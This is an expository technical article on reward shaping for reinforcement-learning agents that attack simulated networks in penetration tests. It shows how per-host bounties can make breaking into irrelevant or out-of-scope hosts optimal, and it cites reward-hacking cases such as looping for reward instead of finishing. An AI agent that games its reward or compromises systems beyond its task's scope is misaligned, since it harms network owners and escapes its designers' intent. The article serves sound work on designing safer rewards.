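# Potential-based reward shaping and unnecessary host compromise in reinforcement-learning attack agents

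## Attack agents, their rewards and unnecessary compromise

Penetration testing is attacking a computer network, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The work is slow and skilled testers are scarce, so researchers have tried to automate it with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These agents mostly train in simulated networks. After every action, the simulator returns a reward, which is a number defined by the designer, and the agent gets no other description of its task.

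The obvious choice is to reward an agent only for reaching the test's target machine. Agents learn slowly from such a reward, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as a fixed amount for each machine the agent breaks into. This practice, called reward shaping, can make it optimal for the agent to break into machines that have nothing to do with its target. A 1999 theorem guarantees that potential-based reward shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal. How well this guarantee protects against unnecessary break-ins depends on exactly what is rewarded and what counts as unnecessary.

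### A simulated attack as a decision process

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward, a starting state and a discount factor. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) presents a simulator built on this model. That simulator was the forerunner of NASim, which *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely adopted simulator of its kind.

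Schwartz's simulated network consists of machines in subnets, with firewalls between the subnets. A state lists, for each machine, whether the agent has compromised it, whether the agent can reach it, and whether each exploitable service on it is present, absent or unknown. The agent can reach a machine if its subnet faces the outside world, or if the agent already holds a machine in the same subnet or a neighbouring one, so each break-in can make more machines reachable. The number of states grows very fast with the size of the network. Eleven machines, the size of Schwartz's example network, with three exploitable services each allow 3³³ (about 5.6 quadrillion) combinations of service knowledge alone.

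The actions are scans, which reveal what a machine is running, and exploits, each of which attacks one kind of service on one machine. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) extends NASim into StochNASim, where an exploit gives only ordinary user access and the agent must then escalate its privileges to gain full control of the host. The transition probabilities determine what follows each action. In Schwartz's simulator, scans always work. An exploit works only if the agent can reach the machine, the machine runs the service and the firewall lets the traffic through, and the designer can set a chance of failure even when these conditions are met. The reward for a step is the value of any newly compromised machine minus the cost of the action, which can represent time, money, skill or the noise that might alert a defender.

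An episode is one complete attack, from the first action until the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of time. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one per cent. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probabilities of taking each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and there may be several. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy without needing the transition probabilities in advance. Schwartz used it for this reason, arguing that exploits and software change too quickly for anyone to keep an accurate model of what each attack will do.

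A tester does not see the full state, however. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that reveal part of the state and has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In StochNASim, an observation contains only the result of the last action, so the operating system that a scan finds at one step is missing from the next observation. A zero can mean either that a scan found a service to be missing or that the agent has never scanned for it, and only the record of past actions distinguishes the two cases. In this setting, an agent knows whatever its whole history of actions and observations supports, even if its neural network has not retained it.

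Memory made a large difference when Simon and colleagues compared several agent designs in StochNASim. The agent that kept a running record of everything it had observed learned fastest and earned the most reward. At the end of training, the agent without memory still took far more actions per episode than the others.

### Base rewards and added rewards

An untrained agent rarely succeeds. To set a time limit for StochNASim, Simon and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that chose actions at random for 100,000 episodes, multiplied the average episode length by ten and rounded up to 5,000 steps. The random agent therefore needed up to about 500 actions on average, in networks of only five to eight hosts, while the better trained agents finished in 15 to 20. An agent rewarded only at the end of such an episode would receive hundreds of penalties before its first reward, and would meanwhile learn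 mainly that actions are penalized. Larger networks make this worse because the agent has more actions to choose from and often a longer chain of hosts to compromise.

Sparse rewards are given only for rare outcomes such as success, while dense rewards also include bonuses or penalties for many intermediate events. One way to train an agent with sparse rewards is to reward novelty as well. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) keeps the simulator's sparse rewards and adds a curiosity bonus, which is larger in situations unfamiliar to the agent. More often, designers reward progress. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses reward values based on the subjective estimates of human experts, with 1,000 for compromising the target host and 100 for discovering useful facts about it. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) observe that many practical tasks with goal states rely on rewards for one-way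 subgoals, which the agent can reach only once per episode. Compromising a host is such a subgoal, at least where the agent cannot lose control of the host again.

Rewards of this sort can also lead an agent away from its task. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) gives the example of the racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent collected items instead of finishing the race because the items earned more reward. The paper's own agents earn a reward for each machine they fully compromise.

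The base reward defines the task, and the shaping reward is whatever a designer adds to it to speed up learning. A goal-only reward is a base reward made up only of a positive reward for the named target and a penalty for actions. Schwartz's formula gives a goal-only reward when only the sensitive machines have a value above zero, as in his example of an ordinary machine worth 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it is a difference in potential, where potential is a function that gives each state a number. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards of other forms.

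A goal-only reward does not suit every test. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* describes a trade-off between exploiting and assessing as much as possible and spending little time on it. If a client wants a list of every machine that an intruder could take, the reward for each machine is part of the base reward, and compromising them all is necessary. The simulator's code does not show whether a reward of 5 for an ordinary host defines the task or only helps the agent learn, because it only adds up one number per step. The designer has to specify which it is, or there is no base reward against which to check whether the shaping has changed the task.

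### A pivot, a target and a bystander

A network of three hosts is enough to show the problem. The agent starts outside the network and can reach only host A. From A it can reach the target, T, and another host, B. A is a pivot, a compromised host that the agent needs in order to reach others. B is a bystander because it leads to no other hosts and taking it does not make T easier to take. Taking a host is a single action that combines the exploit and the privilege escalation, always succeeds, and gives a reward of −3. Taking T adds 100 to that reward and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent knows the whole layout, so it does not need to scan.

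The cost of 3 and the reward of 100 match the exploit cost and the value of a sensitive host in the experiments of Simon and colleagues (2025). The network is an invented example, and the calculations on it are original.

Under the goal-only reward, the first action always earns −3 because A is the only host within reach. The agent can then go straight to T or take B first.

| Route | First action | Second action | Third action | Return |
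|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then T | −3 | 0.99 × 97 = 96.03 | none | 93.03 |
| A, then B, then T | −3 | 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97 | 0.9801 × 97 = 95.07 | 89.10 |

The detour lowers the agent's discounted return by 3.93. Of this, 2.97 is the discounted penalty for breaking into B, and the other 0.96 comes from receiving the 97 for T one step later. Without discounting, the gap would be exactly 3, the penalty for the extra action.

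The direct route is therefore the optimal policy, although no rule protects B. Simon and colleagues (2025) describe an optimal policy as one that earns the highest reward by cutting out unnecessary actions, since every action carries a penalty. That reasoning is sound for a goal-only reward, but it needs more care when the simulator also rewards compromising B, because a break-in that doesn't help the agent reach T can then still increase its total reward. The gap of 3.93 is small next to the reward of 100 for T, and nothing else keeps a reward-maximising agent out of B.

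### When a compromise is irrelevant to the goal

B is an easy case because the agent knows the whole network, including that B does not lead to the goal. Most break-ins in a partially observable network are harder to judge. A goal-irrelevant compromise is a host break-in that, given what the agent knows, does not increase the agent's expected return under the goal-only reward.

To make this exact, let h be the agent's history up to the moment before the break-in, and let V(h) be the highest return it can expect from then on under the goal-only reward. Let h′ be the history after a successful break-in, including anything the agent finds on the host. Nobody knows h′ in advance, so take the average of V(h′) over everything the agent might find, with the probabilities that h supports. The break-in is goal-irrelevant if

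E[V(h′)] ≤ V(h).

The named target is exempt, because its payment arrives with the break-in itself.

Host A passes this test. Compromising it puts the agent one action away from T and raises its best return from 93.03 to 97. Host B fails, because once the agent has A, compromising B leaves the best return at 97. A host can be relevant without being the only route to T. If another host led to T equally well, compromising either one first would raise the best return, and compromising the other would then leave it unchanged. Whether a compromise is relevant therefore depends on when it happens.

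Whether a compromise was unnecessary should be judged by what the agent knew at the time, because breaking into a host can provide information. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), a formal model of the tester's work, describes the tester's state by three sets: her capabilities, the components she knows of and the interfaces she knows of. Successful attacks add to the first set, and scans add to the other two. In practice, a break-in can add both capabilities and knowledge, since a compromised host may hold a password or reveal a route.

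In a variant of the example, the agent holds A but can enter T only with a password, which is on a file host C with probability one half and otherwise out of reach. Before the agent enters C, its expected future return is about 45 (a penalty of 3, then an even chance of 97 one step later). After it enters, its expected future return is 97 if the password is there and 0 if not, an average of 48.5. The break-in is goal-relevant, even when the password is not there and the agent gives up with a total return of −3. If an earlier scan had already shown that C holds no passwords, the same break-in would have been goal-irrelevant, because the expected future return would have been 0 before and after.

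A definition by hindsight would count every dead end as unnecessary, and so would condemn searching, which an agent with partial information cannot avoid.

The left-hand side of the inequality deliberately omits the cost of the break-in itself. If the chance of finding the password on C were only one per cent, entering C would raise the agent's prospects from 0 to 0.97 on average, but the attempt as a whole would return about −2.04. Such a break-in would be relevant to the goal but not worth its cost, which is a different fault from being irrelevant.

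Suppose exploits cannot fail, every action has a positive cost, and the agent may give up at any time, so that V(h) is never negative. A goal-irrelevant break-in with cost c then has an expected return of at most −c + γV(h), which is less than V(h), so no optimal policy for the goal-only reward includes one. If such a break-in becomes optimal, the cause is something the designer added to that reward.

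A weakness of the definition is that few of an agent's early break-ins will count as irrelevant, because an agent that knows very little can seldom rule out that a host holds something useful. The answer also depends on the probabilities used to compute the average. In a simulator these are available, because the networks come from a generator with known settings. StochNASim, for example, generates a new network for every episode. A real network comes with no such distribution, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a host was worth entering. The test is clearest when the history already shows that the host has nothing to offer, as with B.

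### Irrelevant to the goal, or outside the scope

Schwartz defines a penetration test as an authorised attack. The owner agrees to attacks only on certain systems, which make up the scope of the test. Whether a break-in is goal-irrelevant is a separate question, which depends on the target and on what the agent knows.

B may well be in scope, in which case an agent that breaks into it breaches no rule, though it may still do damage. Simon and colleagues (2025) justify penalising exploits more than scans partly by the greater risk of detection and the possible disruption to systems, and both apply to a host that is not the target as much as to the target. The reverse case, in which a goal-relevant host is out of scope, is more serious. Suppose the only route to T runs through a server that belongs to the owner's supplier, who has not agreed to the test. Compromising that server is optimal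 under a goal-only reward, but the tester has no right to do it.

Simulators of this family do not represent the difference. Schwartz's network model has five parts (subnets, topology, machines, services and firewalls), and none of them records which machines the tester may attack. The firewalls only restrict what the agent is able to do. A designer can enforce a scope by leaving forbidden hosts out of the simulation or the set of actions, or can attach a penalty to them. None of these measures would keep the agent out of B, which it is permitted to attack and can reach but has no use for.

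## The policy invariance theorem

Under the goal-only reward, the detour through B costs the agent 3.93. A designer who adds rewards to speed up learning needs to know whether that gap will survive. Ng and colleagues identified a form of shaping reward for which it always does. The designer chooses a potential Φ and pays the agent for each move from a state s to a next state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

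The agent then trains on the sum of the base reward and F. The discount factor γ must be the one the agent uses for its return. F does not depend on the action a, so two exploits that lead from the same state to the same next state earn the same shaping reward, even if one is much noisier.

The sufficiency half of the theorem is that if F has this form, exactly the same policies are optimal with and without it, whatever the transition probabilities and base reward. The necessity half is that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this.

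### Why the shaping rewards cancel out

The shortest proof of sufficiency follows one episode through its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) do in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears in the first bracket with a plus sign, and again in the second with a minus sign once γ multiplies that bracket. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term. If the episode ends after n steps, all that remains is −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ). The second of these is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way, the shaped return G′ is

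G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every episode it could produce loses the same amount. The calculation does not use the transition probabilities.

In the three-host network, the cancellation occurs even with a bad potential. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 20 at the start, 50 once the agent holds A, 80 once it holds both A and B, and 0 when the episode has ended. These invented values are poor guidance because they rate holding B far too highly. Each entry below is the shaped reward for one action, discounted to the start.

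| Route | First action | Second action | Third action | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then T | −3 + 29.5 = 26.5 | 0.99 × (97 − 50) = 46.53 | none | 73.03 |
| A, then B, then T | −3 + 29.5 = 26.5 | 0.99 × (−3 + 29.2) = 25.94 | 0.9801 × (97 − 80) = 16.66 | 69.10 |

Both returns are 20 lower than under the goal-only reward, so the gap between them is still 3.93. Shaping raises the immediate reward for the break-in at B from −3 to 26.2, but it lowers the reward for taking T afterwards from 47 to 17, because the agent leaves a state with a higher potential.

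The same reasoning covers policies that choose at random and exploits that sometimes fail. A policy's expected return is an average over the episodes it might produce. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of each episode, so it subtracts the same amount from the average. Shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies by return, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. It also preserves the difference in return between any two policies, so a policy that fell 3.93 short of the best return before shaping falls 3.93 short afterwards. However, the detour's shortfall is 4.2 per cent of the best return under the goal-only reward and 5.4 per cent under the shaped one, so anyone who reports performance as a percentage of the optimum should calculate it from the base reward.

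Ng and colleagues proved sufficiency in a different way, which gives the shift from every state as well as from the start. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

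The maximum is over the next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Writing Q̂ for Q* − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so Q̂ contains the optimal action values under shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The same shift applies to the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the base reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof also requires that every policy end the episode with probability 1 and that the final state have a potential of zero.

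The proof allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. Ng and colleagues point out that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the highest expected return available from s under the base reward. In the three-host network this potential is 93.03 at the start and 97 once the agent holds A, with or without B. Every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, while breaking into B earns −3.97, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so the practical advice is to approximate them. For a grid world in which the agent has to visit four flags in order and then a goal, Ng and colleagues used

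Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula treats the journey as five equal legs and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one.

### Shaping rewards of any other form

The proof of necessity starts with a shaping reward that is not potential-based and constructs a task in which it changes the optimum. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, follow Ng and colleagues in using only three states. From state 1 the agent can go straight to state 3, where nothing more happens, or it can go through state 2. Let Δ be the extra shaping reward that the agent collects by going through state 2:

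Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3)

For a potential-based reward with zero potential in state 3, Δ is always zero. For any other shaping reward, it is nonzero for some states. Suppose Δ is positive, and choose a base reward that gives Δ/2 for going straight to state 3 and nothing for anything else. Without shaping, the direct route is better by Δ/2. With shaping, the detour gains Δ relative to the direct route, so it is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same base reward makes the detour better without shaping and the direct route better with it.

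The proof starts with F and then chooses transitions and a base reward to suit it. It therefore shows that F changes the optimal policy in some environment, which may not be the designer's own network. Suppose that in the three-host network the only shaping reward is 3 for breaking into B. For the agent that holds A, Δ is 3, so the reward is not potential-based. It cancels the cost of the exploit, but the detour still delays the reward for T by one step. The direct route therefore remains optimal, but its advantage falls from 3.93 to 0.96. If exploits cost 1 instead of 3, the same shaping reward does change the optimum. An agent that holds A can then earn 99 by taking T at once, or 2 + 0.99 × 99 = 100.01 by taking B first.

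Ng and colleagues qualify the necessity result by noting that other forms of shaping may be safe under further assumptions about the MDP. The designer of an attack simulator usually knows something about the transitions, for instance that no agent can enter an internal subnet before it controls a machine next to that subnet. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers the case where the set of possible transitions is known, and the shaping reward must preserve the optimal policies for every base reward and for all transition probabilities consistent with that set. Potential-based shaping is still the only form that does this, provided that wherever the agent could move from one state to either of two others, different actions could lead to each.

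That condition need not hold in an attack simulator. In Schwartz's model, a scan can lead to a state where a service is known to be present or to one where it is known to be absent, and the agent cannot choose which. The result of Jenner and colleagues does not settle what happens in such cases, but it does mean that knowing which break-ins are possible is little help to a designer who wants a reward that is safe across many networks.

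Full knowledge of one network helps much more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, fix the transition probabilities and the discount factor and describe every change to a reward that keeps the set of optimal policies the same. A new reward R₂ qualifies if there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

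E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the highest expected return under the new reward. The formula lets a designer choose new values for the states almost at will, provided that the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short.

This family includes potential-based shaping, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action. For example, if an exploit succeeds half the time, a designer can replace a reward of 5 for either outcome with 10 for success and 0 for failure, because the average is still 5. The shaping reward of 3 for B belongs to the family when the penalty for an exploit is 3, but not when it is 1.

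The wider family is of limited use for designing rewards, because checking that a reward belongs to it requires knowing which actions are optimal under the base reward, and training is meant to find those. It also gives weaker protection than potential-based shaping, which would have left the gap between the two routes at 3.93. The reward of 3 for B reduces the gap to 0.96, so a policy that takes the detour looks much closer to optimal than it is.

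### Loops and the bicycle

Without discounting, the sum of potential-based rewards depends only on the first and last states, so it is zero around any loop. A shaping reward with a positive total around some loop is therefore not potential-based, and the agent may be able to collect that total repeatedly.

The best-known case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The reward function favoured this because the agent earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

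In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward is then worth 2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 with each position toward the goal also adds 3 for a step forward, but it subtracts 3 for a step back. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before shaping.

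Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only for arriving and an added reward of 1 for every move right or down. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the added reward got worse with time because it learned that it could repeat rewarded moves instead of finishing. By direct calculation, at their discount factor of 0.99, moving right and back forever gives a discounted return of about 50, while the roughly 40 moves of the direct route give about 33 plus the discounted reward for the goal.

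The same kind of added reward did less damage in another of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. The aim there is to keep the episode going for as long as possible, so a loop that collects reward forever can be compatible with the task. The added reward still changed the optimum, because it was given for moving the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned, and an agent that kept the pole perfectly upright would have earned none.

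With discounting, potential-based rewards around a loop of n steps from s back to s add up to −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. The discounted version of the loop test, which Jenner and colleagues state formally, instead compares two routes with the same first state, last state and number of steps. Potential-based rewards have the same discounted total on both.

Comparing routes is also the better test for attack simulators. A compromised host usually stays compromised, so an agent seldom returns to an earlier state, and a shaping reward can pass the loop test only because there are no loops to check. Different routes to the same state are common, because an agent can often take two hosts in either order. Suppose the shaping reward is 10 for one host and 5 for the other, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent collects 14.95 by taking the more valuable host first and 14.90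 by taking it second. The totals differ although both routes reach the same state in two steps, so the reward is not potential-based.

### Random networks, hidden states and changing potentials

The original theorem covers a single agent that sees the whole state and has a fixed potential. Attack simulators depart from this setting in several ways, but the cancellation argument still holds for most of them.

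Random starting states are the simplest departure. In StochNASim, the network varies between episodes, and so does the potential of the first state. The agent's policy does not affect which starting state is drawn, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, and does not change the policies' ranking.

However, shaped returns from single episodes in different networks are no longer comparable. If the potential is 20 at the start of one network and 60 at the start of another, shaping lowers the second episode's return by 40 relative to the first, whatever the agent did. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping preserves comparisons between episodes with different starts when the potential has the same value in all starting states. Otherwise, a designer can record the base return separately and use it to compare networks.

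*Potential-based reward shaping for POMDPs* by Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) covers partial observability, but the basic case follows directly from the cancellation. The simulator can compute Φ from the true state, even though the agent does not have access to it. The sum cancels along the true sequence of states, whatever the agent observed, so shaping lowers the expected return of every rule for choosing actions from a history of observations by the same amount. Similarly, after a history h in the middle of an episode, shaping lowers the expected return of every action by the average of Φ over the states still possible given h.

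This argument assumes that the agent cannot use the rewards as evidence. Some agents receive the last reward as an input, and a potential computed from the hidden state can reveal what the agent is supposed to find out. Suppose Φ is higher whenever the agent holds a host in the same subnet as the target. The shaping reward for its first break-in would reveal whether that host is in the target's subnet, and the agent could skip scans it would otherwise need. Its optimal policy may change because it has more information, even though the shaping rewards still cancel. The designer can avoid this by computing Φ only from what the agent has observed. The history then takes the place of the state, and the theorem applies.

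Designers may also want to update a potential during training, for example as they learn which hosts tend to lead to the target. Some researchers had assumed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise for shaping rewards of the form

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The sum cancels as before and leaves only the potential of the first state at the time the episode began. Their experiments include potentials made up of random numbers that never settle.

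The proof requires subtracting the potential that a state had when the agent entered it. If that potential was 50 on entry and is 60 when the agent leaves, a program that looks up the current value will subtract 60 after adding 50. The difference of 10 does not cancel, and its effect on the return depends on the agent's route. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to a choice of initial action values, but Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence fails once the potential changes during training.

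### A defender that learns too

Real networks have defenders, and some researchers train an attacking agent against a defending one. The natural model is a stochastic game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all the players and each player has its own reward. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

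Lu and colleagues proved both halves of the theorem for general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. If every player's shaping reward is potential-based, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original, even when the players have different potentials. If any player's shaping reward is not potential-based, the equilibria differ for some transitions and base rewards.

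The first half also follows from the cancellation. For any fixed defender policy, shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every attacker policy, so the attacker's best responses do not change. The defender's best responses are also unchanged, so the pairs of policies that are best responses to each other stay the same. This holds even while the defender is still learning, because the cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities.

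Some learning methods for zero-sum games rely on the attacker's and defender's rewards adding up to zero. If the designer shapes only the attacker's reward, the rewards no longer do so, although the equilibria are unchanged. Giving the defender the attacker's shaping reward with the opposite sign makes the game zero-sum again, and this reward is also potential-based, with potential −Φ.

The guarantee for games is weaker in practice than the one for a single agent, because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs for the players. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping does not change the set of equilibria but can change which of them the players learn. Suppose a game has one equilibrium in which the attacker attacks the target directly and another in which it first compromises an extra host because the defender concentrates on the direct route. A potential-based reward cannot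 add the second equilibrium to a game that lacks it, but where both exist, it can make training more likely to reach the second.

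## Why a bounty for each compromised host is not a potential

A host bounty is a simple way to reward progress in a simulated attack. The agent receives a one-time reward for compromising a host and keeps that reward until the end of the episode. In the three-host network, a bounty of 5 makes it optimal to break into the bystander B, while potential-based shaping that uses the number of compromised hosts does not. The bounty resembles such shaping because that number is an obvious measure of progress and rises with every break-in.

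### What the bounty pays that shaping does not

Let n(s) be the number of hosts other than the target that the agent has compromised in state s, and let b be the size of the bounty. The potential is then

Φ(s) = b × n(s)

On each step, the bounty pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is b if the agent has just taken a host and 0 otherwise. Potential-based shaping pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The bounty therefore pays more on every step by

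(1 − γ)Φ(s′)

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) splits the shaping reward for a navigation task in the same way, into a term for progress and a small per-step term. For the attack agent, with b = 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the per-step term is 0.05 for each host it holds.

A larger difference appears at the end of the episode. Under potential-based shaping the final state has a potential of zero, so the last step brings a deduction of Φ(s), the value of all the hosts the agent held before that step. This deduction is the terminal repayment, and a bounty has nothing like it. If an episode starts with no compromised hosts and lasts N steps, its potential-based rewards add up to zero, while its discounted bounties add up to

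(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N)] + γᴺΦ(s_N)

Φ(s_N) is b times the number of non-target hosts held at the end. The brackets contain the per-step terms, and the last part is the amount that potential-based shaping would subtract at the end but the bounty does not.

Potential-based shaping gives the agent a reward when it takes a host, deducts one per cent of that reward at each step while the agent holds the host, and deducts the full amount when the episode ends. With a bounty of the same amount, the agent keeps the whole reward.

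The table gives the returns of the two routes through the three-host network with b = 5. These are original calculations, like the others on this network.

| Added reward | A, then T | A, then B, then T | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (goal-only reward) | 93.03 | 89.10 | direct |
| Bounty of 5 per host | 98.03 | 99.05 | detour |
| Potential-based, final potential zero | 93.03 | 89.10 | direct |
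| Same formula, final potential not set to zero | 97.93 | 98.80 | detour |
| Same formula, no shaping reward on the last step | 97.98 | 98.90 | detour |

The bounty for B is worth 4.95 at the start of the episode, which is more than the 3.93 the agent loses by taking the detour. The missing repayment accounts for 4.80 of the bounty's value and the per-step term for 0.15. With correct potential-based shaping, an agent on the detour receives 4.95 for A and 4.90 for B, then loses 10 when it takes T. Discounted to the start, these sum to 4.95 + 4.85 − 9.80 = 0.

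No other choice of potential would turn the bounty into potential-based shaping. If the agent takes a host and scans some other machine, its discounted bounty is 5 if it takes the host first and 4.95 if it scans first, but a potential-based total is the same in either order. The bounty matches a difference in potential on every step before the last only when there is no discounting, and then the only problem is that the bounty isn't repaid on the last step.

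A designer might subtract the bounties when the agent takes T but forget the discount factor. This does no harm in the three-host network, but if the total to be subtracted is large enough, the agent gains by delaying. An agent that holds 40 non-target hosts has collected 200 in bounties, so taking T immediately gives it 97 − 200 = −103. If it first runs a scan with a reward of −1, its return is −1 + 0.99 × (−103) = −102.97, which is slightly better. It then has the same reason to delay at the next step.

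### Repayment at the end of the episode

The fourth row of the table follows the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step and still goes wrong. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains why. After the shaping rewards cancel, the return of an N-step episode still contains γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence because its actions determine where and when the episode ends. In his example, the agent can move from one state to either of two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse final state has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.10). The three-host network has the same structure, because the agent can end the episode with one non-target host (a potential of 5) or with two (a potential of 10).

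Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. This cancels the shaping rewards the agent has collected, whether their sum is positive because the potential rose or negative because it fell. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

Two other rules look similar but do not work. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the step into the goal. The last row of the table applies that rule, and the agent again does better by taking the detour, because it keeps everything it collected before that step. Another rule forbids shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state. That changes nothing when the episode ends at the goal, because the agent takes no action there and the problem is the reward for entering the goal.

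Grześ found one exception: in tasks without discounting, if all final states have the same potential, the leftover term is the same for every episode and doesn't change which policy is optimal. A count of compromised hosts meets this condition only if every episode ends with the same number of them, as it would if the agent had to compromise the whole network. With discounting, even a constant final potential C leaves γᴺC, which favours short episodes if C is positive and long ones if it is negative. Bahrpeyma (2026) states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and that the standard way to ensure this is to set the potential to zero in every final state.

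When an attacker and a defender learn together, the guarantee that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game. Grześ gives an example of a two-player game that ends after two steps, with a reward of +10 if the players coordinate, −10 if they fail to, and +9 if the first player chooses a safe route. Ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player could switch to the safe route, but giving that ending a large enough potential makes it one.

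The shaping term subtracts the accumulated bounties on the step that takes the target, so success can earn a negative reward. With b = 5, an agent that already holds 20 other hosts gets 97 − 100 = −3 for taking T. Taking T is still its best move, because it loses the 100 however the episode ends. To avoid this, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the potential below 0.9 in tasks where the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Similarly, in a network with 50 non-target hosts and a net reward of 97 for the target, b must be below 1.94 to keep the potential below the target's reward.

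Setting final potentials to zero also removes all credit for partial success. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if final potentials are zero and only the goal gives reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return. An agent that took five hosts and then failed does no better than one that took none, and it does worse if actions are penalized. The paper's method does not set final potentials to zero, so it gives up the guarantee for the original task. A designer who thinks five hosts without the target are worth more than none has a different task in mind, and should put that value in the base reward.

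### Step limits and unfinished episodes

Simulators usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ treats the state where this happens as a final state, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the corrected potential as time-dependent, because it keeps its usual values until the last step, where it is zero. Devlin and Kudenko's proof allows potentials that change with time.

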